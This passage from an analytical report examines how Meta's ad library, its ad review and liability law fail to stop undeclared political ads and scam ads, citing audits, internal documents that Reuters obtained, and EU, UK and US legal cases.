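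*No Embargo In Sight*, by Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin of the non-profit AI Forensics, covered far more advertisers because Article 39 had opened the whole of Meta's European library. They ran a language model over 30 million ads that began in January and February 2024 in 16 EU countries. They estimated that buyers had left 66% of political ads undeclared and that Meta had caught fewer than 5% of those. On these figures, Meta's political records held at most about 37% of the ads that belonged there.

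This is far worse than the 2022 result, mainly because the two audits counted different things. Le Pochat and colleagues looked for missed ads only on clearly political pages that had already appeared in the library as political advertisers. AI Forensics included all advertisers, even those who had never declared an ad, and used Meta's broad category of "social issues", which covers health, crime and the economy. Its model was also imperfect. The researchers tested it on a set of ads they had assembled by hand, but across millions of mostly commercial ads, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Still, a simpler check also found a low detection rate: Meta had caught 16.3% of 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron.

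### How auditors traced a Russian campaign

The same AI Forensics audit found pro-Russian ads from the Doppelganger campaign by grouping ads that were identical, reworded or translated versions of one another, then examining the clusters. It found more than 3,800 ads in France and Germany with a combined reach of 38 million, which counts people more than once if they saw several of the ads. Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of them.

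That method works well when content is free to generate, because a buyer who rewords one message a thousand times still produces one cluster. Image matching is easier to defeat. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, January 2025) compared the library with files leaked from the Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind the campaign. It matched 76 of the agency's cartoons to 360 ads, using a technique that recognises a picture even after someone adds a border. A newly generated cartoon with the same message would not match. The agency's minutes from June 2023 already mention using ChatGPT to make memes and cartoons.

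The leak also included 480 screenshots of the agency's own ad accounts, which show costs and clicks that the European library leaves out. In 2022 the agency paid about $3.22 to reach a thousand people. Applying that price to the later ads, the researchers estimated that Meta earned about $330,000 from the campaign between August 2023 and October 2024, after the EU had sanctioned the agency. The estimate assumes that prices stayed the same and covers only the ads that the researchers had found.

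Even this estimate depended on copies made by outsiders. Meta deletes ads from the European library a year after the campaign ends, so many would already have been gone if AI Forensics and Reset Tech, another non-profit, had not archived them.

The payer field was also unreliable. In Meta's European library, buyers had entered a full stop, "0" or "Fake" as the person behind the ad, and Doppelganger's operators used apparently randomly generated names, such as "Dr. Abbey Spencer IV". Unless the platform verifies buyers, a library can meet the letter of Article 39 without showing who paid.

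### The buyer's own declaration

These gaps arise because the long-term record, like the identity check and the disclaimer, depends on the buyer declaring an ad political, unless Meta catches the omission. Buyers with something to hide have good reason not to declare it. Some of the ads in Brazil came from buyers who had overlooked the form, but the Russian operators had written instructions to limit political wording enough to avoid detection.

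Undeclared ads are also a problem for researchers who use these libraries. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) analysed 56,224 ads from 1,549 sponsors, all of which Meta's library listed as political. The study acknowledges that the list may omit some political ads, and it cites an estimate that Meta fails to detect 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the EU. Studies that count political ads this way therefore count mainly those that buyers declared.

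Detecting more ads automatically would help, but it would also block more innocent ones. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) had volunteers post 477 test ads during the 2018 US midterms to see how Facebook and Google applied their new rules. Google wrongly blocked none, while Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of the test ads posted there, including 17.5% of those for government websites.

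Cybersecurity for Democracy recommends an easier improvement, treating every ad from a candidate's or party's page as political, whatever the buyer declares. Like other checks on the payer, this works no matter how many versions of an ad there are. But it would not cover a page like "Clever Finance Kingdom", which Doppelganger used to show Germans a cartoon of taxpayers throwing money into a Ukrainian grave. Recording every ad in full, with no separate treatment for political ones, would work better for such pages, and Cybersecurity for Democracy supports that too.

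### The searches Meta cleaned in Japan

A library is also weak evidence if the company that runs it can predict how officials will search it. In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's library by keyword as a simple test of how well the company was fighting scams. Internal documents quoted in Carrier Management describe how Meta prepared for the test.

Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find fraudulent ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted apparent scams from both the library and Meta's platforms. One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not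 impose the verification rule that Meta had feared.

Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, and built keyword lists for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which removed blocked scam ads from the results, and each search triggered a new check of the ads it returned. Managers proposed abolishing keyword search, but the company decided against it, partly because it expected regulators to object.

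Stone, the Meta spokesperson, called it "disingenuous" to suggest that any of this was misleading. He argued that when Meta deletes a scam ad from the library, it also removes the ad from the platform, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer scam ads for users.

The deletions protected some people, but they also made the search results a worse measure of how many scams remained. Suppose that 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' keywords turn up 300 of them. If Meta deletes those 300, the regulators will find none, but the number on the platform will have fallen by only 3%. The search results had been a rough guide to the total, but after the deletions they mostly reflected how well Meta had guessed the keywords. The change to the default view protected no one, because it hid only ads that Meta had already blocked.

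Free generation makes this worse because a fraudster can replace a deleted ad with a version that avoids the watched words. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called this kind of deletion "regulatory theater".

Regulators could protect themselves by sampling all ads at random instead of searching for keywords, or by keeping their searches secret. Collecting ads from people's own screens, as the Brazilian volunteers did, is even safer because the platform can't remove those afterwards. A regulator's own scanner would have the same weakness as the Japanese searches if it relied on the library. The library is still useful as evidence about a particular ad, since police can use the page name, payer and date if somebody saves a copy in time.

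### The EU's political-ad rules and the platforms' withdrawal

Meta's European library stopped receiving most new political records in October 2025, when the EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took full effect. The regulation requires much more than Article 39 does. Each political ad must carry a label naming the sponsor and the election the ad relates to, with a notice stating how much the sponsor paid, where the money came from and whether the ad was targeted. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years.

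The regulation also restricts who can buy political ads and how platforms can target them. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads in the three months before a vote. A platform may target people only with data they provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political ads, and it may not profile them by sensitive traits such as religion or ethnicity. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

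Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad because it covers messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections. Google also said it lacked reliable data on every local vote. Meta called the requirements unworkable and complained of legal uncertainty. These objections have some substance, since Le Pochat's team, working with Facebook's own definition, could not agree on how to classify nearly a quarter of the flagged ads. But political ads also bring in little of either company's revenue, so it was cheaper to give them up than to rebuild the targeting system around them.

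The withdrawal takes paid ads away from parties that declare honestly what they are buying. It affects other buyers only if the platform detects them, the step the audits found weakest. Facebook did something similar when it paused US political ads around the 2020 election. Cybersecurity for Democracy counted 1,018 advertisers that had run only political ads before the vote and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads despite the pause. A US senator was among the politicians who kept advertising during the pause.

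Doppelganger's operators reacted in much the same way. In June 2024, staff at the Social Design Agency believed that Facebook had banned political ads, although the researchers who analysed the leak know of no such ban. According to the minutes, ads had become impossible in Germany, while "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. Better detection had evidently hurt the operation in Germany. The staff discussed using pictures of cats and celebrities and limiting the share of political text. However, CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads* had counted 275 pro-Russian ads that Meta approved in these four countries, including Germany, between 1 and 27 May. The ads reached more than three million accounts.

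The withdrawal leaves election researchers with less information. A political ad that runs anyway is now listed in the library like any other ad, without a spending figure, and disappears after one year instead of seven. Parties can still post for free on Facebook and YouTube, but ad libraries record those posts only if somebody pays to promote them.

The EU's regulation shares a weakness with the voluntary system, since both rely on the sponsor to declare that an ad is political. Its main advantage is that a false declaration is now an offence, which should deter a national party more than it deters a company in Moscow.

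### State record-keeping laws in the United States

Platforms had already withdrawn from political ads in parts of the United States. In 2018, in response to the Russian ads, Maryland passed a law requiring any website with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish details of each political ad within 48 hours of the sale and keep them for a year after the election. Google then stopped selling political ads in the state.

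In Washington Post v. McManus (2019), the appeals court treated Google's withdrawal as a sign that the law was reducing political speech. It also found that the law fitted its purpose badly, because most of the Russian material from 2016 consisted of unpaid posts or of ads that did not mention a candidate, and the law covered neither. The court ruled for the newspapers that had sued but did not decide whether a state could impose the same duty on a company like Facebook.

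Washington State has had more success. Its law dates from the 1970s and applies to anyone who sells political advertising, including newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Sellers must disclose the buyer's name and address, the cost and the method of payment to anyone who asks, and online platforms must also describe the targeting and the audience. Google and Facebook announced in 2018 that they would stop selling such ads in the state, but ads kept appearing on Facebook, and the company did not give full records to people who requested them. In 2022 a judge found 822 violations and fined Meta $24.7 million, about $30,000 each. A state appeals court upheld the penalty in December 2024 and rejected Meta's argument that the law violated free speech.

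Differences between the two laws help to explain the results. Maryland's law singled out websites and made them publish everything in advance, while Washington's covers every medium and requires records only on request. The fine is also much larger than a political ad is usually worth to the platform, so Meta has a reason either to keep records or to detect the ads it says it doesn't sell.

A platform can avoid any law on political ads by refusing to sell them. Article 39 covers all advertising, so Meta would have to stop selling ads in Europe to avoid it. A US state that copied Article 39 would still have to deal with McManus, because newspapers sell ordinary ads too, but it could set its threshold closer to the EU's 45 million users than to Maryland's 100,000 visitors.

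## Screening ads before and after they run

Ad libraries help outsiders find a bad ad once it is running. Ad review gives the platform a chance to stop the ad before it runs, and another chance later if a new scan or a user's report flags it.

### What the review can see

Software checks the ad's text, pictures, video and link, and people mostly see the doubtful cases.

Fraudsters try to show the screening software something harmless. The Canadian scam pages did this by checking each visitor's country. *Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024), by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team, describes pages that also check the visitor's browser and whether the visitor arrived through Facebook. The pages turn away visitors from internet addresses known to belong to Facebook, Google or the Polish authorities. Anyone who looks like an analyst or a bot may see a harmless page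 about business coaching.

Fraudsters also disguise the ad itself. Some place the scam in one part of a larger picture and use Meta's ad tools to show users only that part. Others put the scam at the start of a 30-minute video and fill the rest with a still image. Meta's tools also let a buyer display the address of a trusted site, such as the news site gazeta.pl, on an ad that leads somewhere else.

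Review can also fail because the rules are too narrow. In autumn 2024 the Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The others included fake concert tickets, implausible 80% discounts on designer clothes and job ads from firms posing as big technology companies. Software that applied Meta's rules perfectly would still have approved about 112 of the 146.

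Who bought a flagged ad affects how soon a person reviews it and whether it keeps running in the meantime. Meta often shuts down an ordinary buyer's flagged ad at once, but ads bought through its top Chinese agencies stay up until a person checks them, which can take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to gain "massive impressions". The human check protects honest clients from software errors, and pausing the ads until it is done would also protect users.

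### The 95% bar and the penalty price

According to internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the Reuters articles in full.

A company that bans advertisers only when it is at least 95% certain they are fraudsters is treating one wrongful ban as at least as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. At exactly 95% certainty, bans would hit 19 fraudsters for every honest business. That trade-off might be reasonable if a ban destroyed a small firm, but it is harder to defend when the platform could instead pause the account and ask for identity documents.

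Meta charges advertisers more if it suspects them of running scams but they fall below its threshold for a ban. It adds a "penalty bid" before each auction, so a suspect has to offer more than an honest rival to win the same slot. Meta's documents described this as a centrepiece of its efforts against scams. Stone, Meta's spokesperson, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which suggests that the surcharge was not simply a way to earn more from fraud.

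A higher price per impression reduces a scam's profit, and in the illustrative campaign, doubling it from one cent to two eliminated the profit. But call centres that take tens of thousands of dollars from a victim can afford a surcharge, and Meta has less reason to investigate a suspected scammer who pays extra. More than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices, and Meta responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

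A small advertiser could promote financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Meta told CERT Polska that its strike system starts with a warning and adds restrictions after repeated violations. CERT Polska (2025) objected that this suits ordinary users but not pages that exist only to deceive. For example, a page called Gwen Erasmus ran fraudulent ads in February 2025. Meta removed the ads but not the page, which posted them again and disappeared in March.

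### Meta's estimates and its objections

The estimates in Santa Clara County's complaint, 15 billion scam ads a day and $7 billion a year in revenue, also appear in Meta's internal documents from late 2024. Both cover only "higher risk" ads, those with clear signs of fraud. The 15 billion is the number of times ads were shown, so one ad seen by a million people counts a million times.

The best-known figure is Meta's late-2024 projection that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for both scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it had counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower but declined to give it. Meta also told Platformer, which published *Meta has a scam problem*, that fraud brought in less than 10% of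 revenue, but didn't give an exact figure.

Stone's objection may be right, since any classifier loose enough to catch most scams will also flag some honest ads. But executives used the 10.1% figure as the baseline for their targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. They evidently trusted it enough to plan with, and Meta has not published a better estimate.

In the first half of 2025, the company also barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost it more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

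Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year. By May 2026, Meta was saying it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. Google said it blocks more than 99% of violating ads before they run.

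These percentages leave out scams the company never recognised, and they can rise when a platform rejects valid user reports. Suppose Meta's software finds 460 scam ads and users correctly report another 200. If Meta accepts only 40 of those reports, it removes 500 ads, 92% of them before any user reported them. If it accepts all 200, it removes 660 ads and the share drops to 70%, although users are better protected.

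A fall in user reports is also ambiguous, because people may report less when they see fewer scams or when reporting seems pointless. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but they gave users reason to think that reporting ads was pointless too.

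### The pause in China

Meta's dealings with Chinese advertisers are the clearest evidence that stricter enforcement can work. China blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets its companies advertise on them abroad, and in 2024 those companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta. Meta staff calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

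Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, using what Reuters described as stepped-up enforcement tools. In the second half of 2024, the bad share fell from 19% to 9%. Meta asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document. It later disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on admitting new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the bad share had risen to about 16%.

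Stone disputed that account of the motive. He said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, also reported that Meta had removed or rejected more than 46 million ads placed through Chinese resellers in 18 months. The bad share still rose again during that period.

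The sums help explain the pause. Ten percentage points of $18.4 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, or $900 million in six months. Meta would have lost less than that, because other advertisers would have bought some of the vacated slots. Even so, repeating the crackdown would probably have cost more than the $135 million that the enforcement team was allowed to cost the company in the first half of 2025.

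The same pressure appeared on a smaller scale in May 2025, when Meta staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of that spending came from accounts with agency protections. Asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million and predicted that the advertisers would return through other accounts. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

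Leathern, who ran Facebook's verification of political advertisers, suggested measuring each agency's violation rate and dropping the worst. This would penalize a business that Meta can identify and that has commissions to lose. Meta started paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads, but judging by the May figures, the lower commissions had not changed much.

### What happens when someone reports an ad

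From January to November 2024, CERT Polska used an ordinary Facebook account to report 122 ads it considered fraudulent. Meta left up 106, removed 10 and did not answer 6 reports. Poland's digital affairs minister cited the same result in August 2026, when it was nearly two years old, according to The Standard's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 million*.

*Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that consumer groups in 13 countries sent 893 notices about ads for financial scams between December 2025 and March 2026.

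| Test | Notices | Removed after notice | Rejected | Ignored | Gone before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska, Meta, 2024 | 122 | 10 (8%) | 106 (87%) | 6 (5%) | not recorded |
| BEUC, Meta, 2025–26 | 503 | 146 (29%) | 216 (43%) | 90 (18%) | 51 (10%) |
| BEUC, TikTok, 2025–26 | 360 | 79 (22%) | 74 (21%) | 73 (20%) | 134 (37%) |
| BEUC, Google, 2025–26 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |

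Meta removed a larger share in the later test, but the tests used different ads and different people to report them. Google's 30 notices are too few to support a ranking. In both tests, the testers decided what counted as fraud, and some of the rejected ads may have followed the platform's rules, as most of the Singapore examples did.

A rejected report also doesn't prove that Meta did nothing. CERT Polska noticed that Meta had blocked the Gwen Erasmus page while reports about related ads stayed unresolved, and suspected that the status messages might be wrong. If so, someone who reported an ad would be told that Meta had taken no action even when it had.

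Meta gave the Polish team a form that puts its reports ahead of others in the queue. But specialists must first find each ad's exact identifier, often through the ad library, where a new ad can take up to 24 hours to appear. CERT Polska estimates that the average phishing campaign lasts 21 hours from first victim to last, and that more than half the victims hand over their data in the first hour. Priority reporting helps Meta learn about new schemes but comes too late for most of the people who saw the ad.

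### Ten times as many ads

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 ads, of which 2%, or 20,000, are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It correctly flags 18,000 ads, wrongly flags 9,800, and misses 2,000 scams. More than a third of its flags are wrong, even with a 1% error rate on honest ads, because there are 49 honest ads for every fraudulent one.

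A stricter setting wrongly flags fewer honest ads but misses more scams. If the software caught only half the scams and wrongly flagged one honest ad in 2,000, it would make 10,000 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 10,000 scams instead of 2,000. Meta's standard is stricter than this, because Meta requires 95% certainty about each advertiser it bans, not just 95% accuracy on average.

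Free generation could multiply the number of ads in two ways, depending on whether honest advertisers also make more.

| | 1 million ads | Everyone makes ten times as many | Only fraudsters do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams caught | 18,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Scams missed | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest ads wrongly flagged | 9,800 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 65% | 95% |
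| Staff hours, at three minutes a flag | 1,390 | 13,900 | 9,490 |

If everyone makes ten times as many ads and staff can still check only 27,800 flagged ads, the software's error rates stay the same, but 250,200 other flagged ads go unchecked. The platform can leave those ads running, including 162,000 scams, or take them all down, including 88,200 honest ads.

Counting strikes also fails when honest advertisers run many ads. At a 1% error rate, an honest shop with 100 ads gets one wrong strike on average and is very unlikely to reach eight. If the shop uses AI to make 1,000 versions, it can expect ten wrong strikes and would probably lose its account. A platform could raise the limit for everyone, which is perhaps how some large accounts survived 500 strikes, but that would also help fraudsters. Limiting the share of an account's ads that break the rules, instead of the number, would avoid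 the problem.

The strike limit also determines how many scam ads each account gets through. If review catches 90% of a fraudster's ads and bans the account after catching eight, an average of 0.9 ads get through before the ban. With a limit of 500, about 56 do. Even one may be enough, because the fraudster can put the whole budget behind it. Removing 90% of the ads may therefore reduce how often users see scam ads by much less than 90%.

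Wrongly flagged advertisers can appeal, usually by asking for another review. The EU's DSA requires platforms to offer a free complaints process to people whose content they remove and people whose reports they reject, and platforms may not decide these complaints by software alone. Handling complaints also takes more staff as the number of ads grows. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a provisional finding that Meta does not let users challenge its decisions effectively.

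### Matching known ads and recognising new ones

The cheapest way to stop a repeated scam is to compare each new ad with those the platform has already removed. Software reduces each picture or video to a short numerical fingerprint, designed to stay almost the same when the file is slightly cropped or compressed. The software blocks a new ad if its fingerprint is close enough to that of a removed ad.

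Fingerprint matching can only block ads that somebody has already found, and a fraudster who can generate content for free doesn't need to use the same ad twice. As with the Doppelganger cartoons, a newly generated picture or video gets past the filter because its fingerprint will be nowhere near the old one. Loosening the match to catch it would also catch honest ads that look similar.

Delays in removing ads matter more when the ads are short-lived. In *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, a study for Austria's regulator, Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025) identified 634,041 fraudulent or problematic ads within three months. About 70% were for online gambling, and 83,216 were for investment fraud. Meta had already removed 62.4% of the ads when the researchers collected them, but the full set had been shown about a billion times in the EU, or roughly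 1,600 times per ad. Many ran for only days or hours. New ads also appeared from pages that Meta had marked as disabled, so removal did not always stop the account behind them.

Features that a fraudster cannot easily change are better targets for detection. Every version of a fake celebrity endorsement, for example, has to look like the celebrity. When Meta's software flags an ad as suspicious, face matching compares the face in the ad with the public figure's profile pictures. If they match and Meta judges the ad to be a scam, it blocks the ad. In tests, this more than doubled the number of fraudulent ads that Meta detected and removed, according to PPC Land, though Meta did not publish the starting number.

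In the EU, where the face-matching system became available in March 2025, biometric data rules require public figures to agree to its use first. CERT Polska had seen fraudsters use more than 139 well-known people in ads aimed at Poland, and it expected them to move on to faces that nobody had registered. Fraudsters also run ads without famous faces. Polish users saw ads for fake platforms such as "Immediate Edge" and for a law firm called "Fraud Prevention Center", which offered to recover lost money. Face matching would also miss the AI-generated police officers in the Singapore ads, unless they resembled registered people.

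AI-based review goes further because a language model can judge what an ad offers. It can recognise a promise of guaranteed profit in wording it has never seen, in Polish as well as English, and compare the promise with the page behind the link. Its cost grows with the number of ads, but computing time is much easier to add than trained staff. In 2024 Google suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts, up from 12.7 million the year before, and PPC Land links the rise to the company's AI systems. These figures don't show how many fraudsters got through or returned.

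How much a better model helps depends on how the company uses it. A more accurate model would lower both error rates in the arithmetic above, but it would not fix narrow rules or a high bar for banning advertisers. Running it also takes computing power, and Meta told its safety staff to restrict their use of computing power around 2023, when virtual reality and AI projects had priority. Meta's ad-making tool can also undermine the review. It suggested the line "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system" to Horwitz.

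Reviewers can also group ads by the apps and infrastructure behind them. In one Polish case involving apps that ran up charges on victims' phone bills, CERT Polska preserved 1,235 ads and linked 852 of them to 17 apps through shared code or infrastructure. Blocking ads for those apps would have stopped more than two thirds of the collection, even if the fraudsters had reworded them.

CERT Polska keeps a Warning List of dangerous web addresses, which telecom companies use to block them. In 2023 it blocked 32,000 addresses related to fake investments. CERT Polska asked Meta to automatically reject ads that led to an address on the list, but Meta refused. Meta instead proposed a global list, run by an outside organisation, that its moderators would use as one signal, and gave no date for it. In December 2026 the European Commission suggested that Meta exchange warnings with trusted outsiders,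 including banks, and give its human reviewers better training and resources. It also criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically.

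## Making platforms answer for the ads they sell

Stricter screening means turning away paying customers, so a platform has little financial reason to do it unless carrying a fraudulent ad costs it something. Liability creates that cost by legally requiring the platform to compensate victims or pay a penalty.

### When refusing an ad pays

Suppose an ad earns the platform a profit of m and has a probability q of being fraudulent. If the platform must pay L for each fraudulent ad it carries, accepting the ad earns it m − q·L on average. A platform that cares only about money refuses the ad when q exceeds m/L. Carrying one more ad costs almost nothing, so m for a $100 ad is close to $100.

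| Cost to the platform of a fraudulent $100 ad (L) | Refuses the ad if the fraud probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $50 | Never refuses |
| $105 | 95% |
| $200 | 50% |
| $400 | 25% |
| $1,000 | 10% |

A platform that acts only when it is 95% certain of fraud, the threshold Meta uses for banning advertisers, is behaving as if a fraudulent $100 ad cost it about $105.

The illustrative scam campaign took $20,000 from victims with $10,000 of ads, or $200 for every $100 spent. A platform that had to repay victims in full would refuse any ad that was more than 50% likely to be fraudulent. If AI made the ads twice as convincing, victims' losses per $100 of ads (L) would rise to $400, and the platform's threshold for refusing ads would fall to 25% without any change in the law. Splitting the campaign into 4,000 versions would not reduce this liability, because it depends on what victims lose.

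Many victims never file a claim, though. If only a third recovered their money from the platform, L would be about $67, and the platform would make $33 even on an ad it knew to be fraudulent. Meta seems to have been in a similar position. According to internal documents that Reuters reported in November 2025, it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, while "higher risk" scam ads brought in about $7 billion a year. The fines would have been at most about $14 for every $100 of one year's revenue from those ads.

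The formula overstates what a platform loses by refusing one ad, because another advertiser takes the slot. If the next bidder would pay $80, m is only $20, and a liability of $200 gives a bar of 10%. Replacement bidders offset less of the loss in a broad crackdown, which removes many bidders at once and lowers the price of the slots they leave.

The formula also leaves out the cost of turning away honest advertisers by mistake. If refusing one costs the platform H in future business, the bar for refusing an ad rises to (m + H)/(L + H). With L at $1,000 and H at $300, it goes from 10% to 31%. But the platform does not bear the advertiser's own loss, such as a florist's missed Mother's Day sales, so a large L can make it refuse too many honest advertisers.

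A platform can also accept a risky ad and charge more for it, as Meta does with its penalty bids. If an ad has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and the platform would owe $1,000 for the fraud, an extra $50 would cover the expected cost. A fraudster who takes $200 from victims for each $100 of ads can afford the surcharge more easily than most shops, so it may drive out honest buyers first.

### European fines and shared losses

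Legal systems differ in what makes a platform pay.

| Legal route | What makes the platform pay | Most it can owe |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads | 6% of yearly worldwide turnover, plus daily payments for defying a decision |
| EU payment rules | Leaving fraud online after a warning | What the bank refunded to the victim |
| UK Online Safety Act | Inadequate systems against fraudulent ads | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
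| US contract claim | Breaking its own promise to users | Usually the users' losses |

Under the DSA, a platform is generally not liable for illegal content until it learns of the content, and must then act quickly. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. In preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, the European Commission concluded that Meta had not met this second duty. Meta's first four annual reports identified scam ads as a risk, but the risk stayed largely the same. The Commission also faulted Meta's analysis of familiar tactics, such as AI-made content in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment.

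Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Stone also said the Commission had overlooked work that users don't see, according to Markovic's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision.

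Meta's 2025 revenue was above $200 billion, so the 6% cap on a fine is more than $12 billion. The Commission's fines have so far been far below its caps. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach* compares the €120 million fine for X with the €200 million fine for the online marketplace Temu in May 2026. If a fifth of Meta's $7 billion a year from such ads comes from the EU, four years of them brought in $5.6 billion. A $12 billion fine would be about 2.1 times that revenue, while a fine the size of Temu's would be about 4% of it.

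Unlike a charge on each ad, a fine for weak systems also barely increases when a platform runs one more scam ad. The daily payments create steadier pressure. If a platform defies a final decision, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For Meta, the maximum would be about $27 million a day, more than the roughly $19 million a day it allegedly earns from higher-risk scam ads worldwide.

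The EU's new payment rules would tie the amount a platform owes to victims' losses. Under the text that Parliament and Council negotiators agreed in November 2025, a bank would have to refund a customer who approves a payment because a fraudster posed as the bank. The bank could then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and did not remove it. The largest platforms would also have to check that advertisers of financial services have permission to sell them.

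These rules have two gaps. The refund right may not cover victims of fake investment platforms, because those scammers usually don't pose as a bank. The ad platform's liability also starts only after a warning. CERT Polska put the average length of a phishing campaign at 21 hours, and a fraudster who can generate content for free can replace a reported ad with an unreported version. If the ad platform owes money only for reported ads, running 4,000 versions of an ad does reduce its liability.

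Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has also required payment firms to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Social media companies pay nothing under the scheme, although UK Finance, the banks' trade association, says about 70% of cases start online.

Sharing losses gives each company a reason to use the information only it has, about either the ad or the payment. But if the platform in the illustrative campaign bore half the losses, L would be $100, the same amount the ad earns. The platform would then gain nothing by refusing even an ad it knew to be a scam, unless it could resell the slot.

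The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest social media and search services to run proportionate systems that keep people from encountering fraudulent ads and quickly remove any that are reported. These duties depend on Ofcom drawing up a register of services and a code of practice, and that work ran well behind its original timetable.

### Section 230 and paid ads

In the United States, Section 230 often sets L to zero because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It has no exception for paid content, and US courts had applied it to scam ads for years, as the law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*. But anyone who helped create or develop the content, even "in part", counts as a provider of it and loses the protection for that content. Most cases over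 scam ads therefore depend on the platform's own conduct.

Christopher Calise bought a car-assembly kit from a Facebook advertiser and complained about the ad. Facebook removed it, but the advertiser came back under a new name. He and another buyer sued, alleging that Meta courted Chinese advertisers although it knew that many broke its rules. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 barred every claim except those based on a contract. The judges wrote that Meta's "solicitation" of advertisers or "assistance" to them did not remove the protection without more evidence that Meta had contributed to the ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Suit Over Scam Ads*.

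The contract claims survived because Meta's terms of service said it would take "appropriate action" against harmful content. If Meta meant that as a binding promise, it owed users "a contractual duty separate from its status as a publisher", as quoted in Advertising Law Updates' *CDA Doesn't Bar Breach of Contract Claims*. The trial judge let those claims proceed in September 2025 and gave Meta permission in January 2026 to seek an early appeal. Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, objected to how much weight the judge gave the vague word "appropriate". Consumer advocates weighed in on the appeal in August 2026 with the National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta*.

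Even a win would be a fragile basis for liability, because Meta writes the contract and could promise less in future. A rival that made no such promises would not be liable in the same way.

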